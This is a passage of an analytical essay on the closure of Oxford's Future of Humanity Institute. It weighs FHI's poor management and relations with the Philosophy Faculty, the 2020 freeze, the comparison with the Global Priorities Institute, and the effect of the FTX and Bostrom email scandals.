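Several people who helped run FHI think it caused much of its own trouble with Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute in the early 2010s, later wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", a remark that Ough quotes. He thought Bostrom had handled the Faculty badly, and that this was probably the largest cause of the closure.

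Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that Oxford had sometimes behaved very badly, but he thought its conduct was roughly what anyone should expect from a thousand-year-old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom knew what Oxford was like when he set up FHI there, and the university's name gave the young institute a lot of credibility. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom therefore had to either learn to work within the rules or take FHI elsewhere.

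He also disliked that FHI praised administrators for working extreme hours when it should have fixed whatever made those hours necessary. He thought it could have done this before resentment built up on both sides.

A former colleague who had also spent years managing relations with the Faculty replied that the blame should be divided differently, apparently with more of it on Oxford. Even so, the colleague compared the job to being caught between two belt grinders, one bigger than the other, presumably meaning Oxford and FHI respectively.

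Ó hÉigeartaigh had left to run CSER in Cambridge by 2015, so he did not see the 2018 award or the freeze from inside. His evidence is most useful for dating the friction, because it shows that FHI was already annoying its host when it had little money. The large grants therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

The offences were small. Ough reports that the university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges. None of this would justify closing an institute, but it could easily make a small administrative office dread hearing from FHI.

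### Cotton-Barratt's letter and Sandberg's admissions

Cotton-Barratt, who led the Research Scholars Programme, is a better witness for the later years. He resigned in August 2021, several months into the freeze. In his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was disinclined to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had hurt the institute.

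Cotton-Barratt had sent the letter to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some of its allies, and somebody else passed it to the Faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it "set us back administratively by about a year". This suggests that FHI was still trying to win the Faculty's confidence in 2021, and that the quality of its management was part of the dispute.

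Other testimony supports the letter. By all accounts Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty. Tanya Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, said she knocked on his office door only seven or eight times in five years. Bostrom guarded his staff's time to think as carefully as his own, which was much of FHI's appeal, but the institute still needed someone to deal with Oxford. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was good in a philosopher but bad in someone running an institute in a political setting. Cremer also thinks much of FHI's research was poor, so she is a less sympathetic critic than Cotton-Barratt, but they largely agree about Bostrom as a manager.

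Senior staff considered a remedy in which Bostrom would keep directing the research and a chief executive would take over the management, but they never put it into practice.

Sandberg, who elsewhere blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", admits in the final report that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He also admits that FHI made serious missteps when communicating with other parts of Oxford, because it misjudged how people would take its messages, and that it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure as it grew. These admissions are especially credible because Sandberg was loyal to FHI and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

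### A large institute in a philosophy faculty

Another explanation, which does not require anyone to have behaved especially badly, is that FHI and the Faculty valued different kinds of work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's currency was "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that get cited a lot", while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Advising a government or coining a useful concept was a success by FHI's standards, but the Faculty had little reason to count either as an achievement in philosophy. A don from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute.

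At its peak, FHI was larger than the Faculty that housed it. After the closure, Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform" from a philosophy faculty at a time when most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, according to the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. But the researchers' different backgrounds also help the Faculty's case, because it was responsible for employing dozens of people whose work its own members were often not qualified to judge.

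Scarce funding had kept FHI's work recognisable to other academics. Ough reports that the mismatch grew as the institute became better known and attracted funding with fewer obligations. Its staff also came under less pressure to publish in traditional ways. FHI gained the freedom it had always wanted, but had less reason to do work that the Faculty valued.

This seems to conflict with one of the main lessons in the final report. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is more valuable than large amounts of funding, because important research often begins before a subject is fashionable. He is probably right about the research, but the trouble after 2018 came at least as much from the size and speed of the funding as from its lack of restrictions. If the 2018 award had been spread over ten years instead of three, it would have come to at most about £1.3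 million a year, slightly more than FHI's entire budget in 2017. FHI could still have doubled in size, and the Faculty would have had far fewer appointments to process at once.

The structural explanation does not easily explain the timing. FHI and the Faculty had different standards from the start, but relations took thirteen years to become critical. In 2018, FHI won its largest award and the Faculty got a new chair, Chris Timpson. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Timpson arrived. Timpson declined to comment. Because the two changes came in the same year, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the deterioration.

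### The Global Priorities Institute

The best comparison is with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in the same Faculty in 2018. It studied how people can do the most good, and it shared FHI's main funder and many of its interests, including existential risk and AI. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, GPI began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors.

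The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was much easier for philosophers to understand. Its website lists papers in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and it held 20 academic workshops. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Ough calls GPI "less zany" than FHI and "more academically legible", and in his 2025 book he cites it as proof that such an institute could survive the Faculty's bureaucracy.

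GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years and fifteen months after FHI. Its website gives no reason. Some of its activity has continued, and PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists a further meeting in Oxford for June 2026. But GPI can no longer serve as the example of an institute that behaved well and survived, and FHI lasted more than twice as long. GPI's history is still evidence of what the Faculty was willing to do during FHI's freeze.

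### Was the freeze aimed at FHI?

Somebody at Oxford probably made a decision about FHI in particular. The university-wide recruitment freeze does not explain the later stop on FHI's fundraising, and no account mentions a similar stop at GPI. Good Ventures records a grant of £2,391,333 from Open Philanthropy to GPI, paid through the university over four years for general support. The page's conversion to dollars implies a rate of about $1.39 to the pound. This suggests the grant dates from 2021, because the pound reached that level only in that year after GPI's previous grant, in April 2020. So Oxford was evidently accepting new general funding for GPI while FHI's freeze was in place.

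FHI also received money through Oxford in 2021, so the contrast is only partial. But FHI's grant was for its early-career programmes, whereas GPI could use its grant for any of its work.

The former staff believed Oxford meant to harm FHI, but a worried employer might have imposed the same freeze without that intent. FHI had grown quickly, its administrators were exhausted, and its director took little interest in the Faculty. Stopping recruitment until FHI improved its management would have been a harsh but understandable response.

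If the freeze was meant to get FHI to fix its management, the Faculty should have told FHI what to change and lifted the freeze once it had done so. No conditions of this kind have become public, and the freeze lasted until the Faculty decided to end the remaining contracts. That explanation is therefore less convincing for 2023 than for 2020. The Faculty may have started with a real concern about management and later given up on FHI.

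The evidence is also one-sided, because nobody who imposed the freeze has explained it in public, while FHI's former staff have talked at length. Much of their testimony comes from Ough's article in *Asterisk*, which might be expected to favour FHI because the magazine's funder, Open Philanthropy, became involved in the dispute. But the stories about the SIM card and Cotton-Barratt's letter appeared in the same article, and they are more credible because they come from a friendly publication.

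### Did the Faculty's capacity or FHI's management limit spending?

Oxford has never publicly given a specific reason for the closure. In a statement, the university said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration", and it recognised the institute's "important contribution" to an emerging field. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement. Bostrom says Oxford privately told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

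The Faculty's lack of capacity is a good explanation for why money went unspent in 2019 and early 2020, when FHI was at its largest and the Faculty had a record donation to administer. But FHI's management probably made the shortage worse, because each missing risk assessment or unexplained bill took up time that the Faculty could have spent on appointments.

Lack of capacity is much weaker as a reason for closing FHI in 2024. The institute had shrunk to its 2017 size by June 2022, and the freeze continued after that, so it should have been far easier to manage than it had been five years earlier. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI. He may be wrong, and closing FHI may have freed some of the staff time that the lab needed. Still,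 the Faculty evidently had room for a new institute in this area, so by then it probably lacked the will to keep managing FHI.

GPI's experience also makes the hiring rules look somewhat less rigid. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, but GPI's second director, Eva Vivalt, came from economics. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt says she took leave from the University of Toronto to do the job. A temporary appointment may have been easier to arrange than a permanent senior post. Still, hers shows that an institute on good terms with the Faculty could sometimes hire a senior person from another discipline.

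### Did it matter whose money it was?

Oxford does not seem to have objected to Open Philanthropy's money itself. In *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy thanked Open Philanthropy, Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria for their "generous philanthropic support". A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism described the Faculty's dislike of effective altruism to Ough as a "weird beef", but the Faculty still housed the institute, which was closely tied to that movement.

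Relying on one very large funder did, however, tempt FHI to use that funder's influence with the university. At some point FHI asked Open Philanthropy to argue to Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well". That is understandable, since FHI had gone over the Faculty's head and sent the donor behind the largest gift in the Faculty's history to argue about how Oxford should govern one of its own institutes. Open Philanthropy may have made the case politely, and it was reasonable to want its grant to be usable. But the request could easily have looked like pressure from a donor, and it confirmed that FHI would rather escape the Faculty than repair the relationship.

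Ough does not date the approach, so it may have contributed to the freeze or been a response to it.

### Did scandal decide the outcome?

The freeze began in late 2020, too early for scandal to explain it. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022, and Bostrom's old email became public in January 2023. By then FHI had already lost GovAI, Cotton-Barratt, Singh and many of its junior researchers. Someone who advised a review of FHI's position within Oxford before the email became public later recalled that relations were already highly dysfunctional.

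The collapse of FTX hurt FHI mainly by association. In summer 2022 many people in its building, including some FHI staff, were travelling to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried planned to give away large sums for work on humanity's long-term future. His fraud embarrassed the whole movement. The collapse also removed a possible second major funder, although FHI would still have needed Oxford's permission to take his money.

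The email did more direct damage. In 1996, Bostrom, then 23, had written on a mailing list for human enhancement enthusiasts that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur in describing how readers would take the claim. When he learned that a critic was about to publish the email, he released it himself with an apology that called it "disgusting". The apology drew further criticism, including from FHI staff, partly because Bostrom did not reject the idea of genetic differences between groups and said the question was outside his expertise.

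Oxford suspended Bostrom during its inquiry and forbade him to contact colleagues or do any work for FHI. Ough heard that when the staff asked about their future, the university refused to speak to them because it was a matter for the director. So for several months nobody could negotiate for an institute that was already failing. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to his duties, and a few months later the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

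Bostrom asked whether the email had influenced the closure, and says Oxford told him it had not. That may be true of the formal decision. But the Faculty could have rescued FHI at any time since 2020, and after January 2023 people at Oxford had much less reason to argue for it. In his eulogy for the institute, Toby Ord said its death had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. This seems to overstate the role of the scandals, which probably hastened the end of an institute that was already unlikely to survive.

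There is less evidence that Elon Musk's name mattered. Ough calls Musk's enthusiasm a "reputational hazard" for FHI, and some of the press coverage did mention him. The *Guardian* reported the closure of an institute run by an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", and the Oxford Times put "Elon Musk funded" in its headline, nearly nine years after a gift that had reached FHI through another organisation. Cherwell's headline, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, didn't mention Musk. But all of this coverage appeared after Oxford had made its decision, and none of the former staff's accounts describes anyone at the university objecting to Musk's money.
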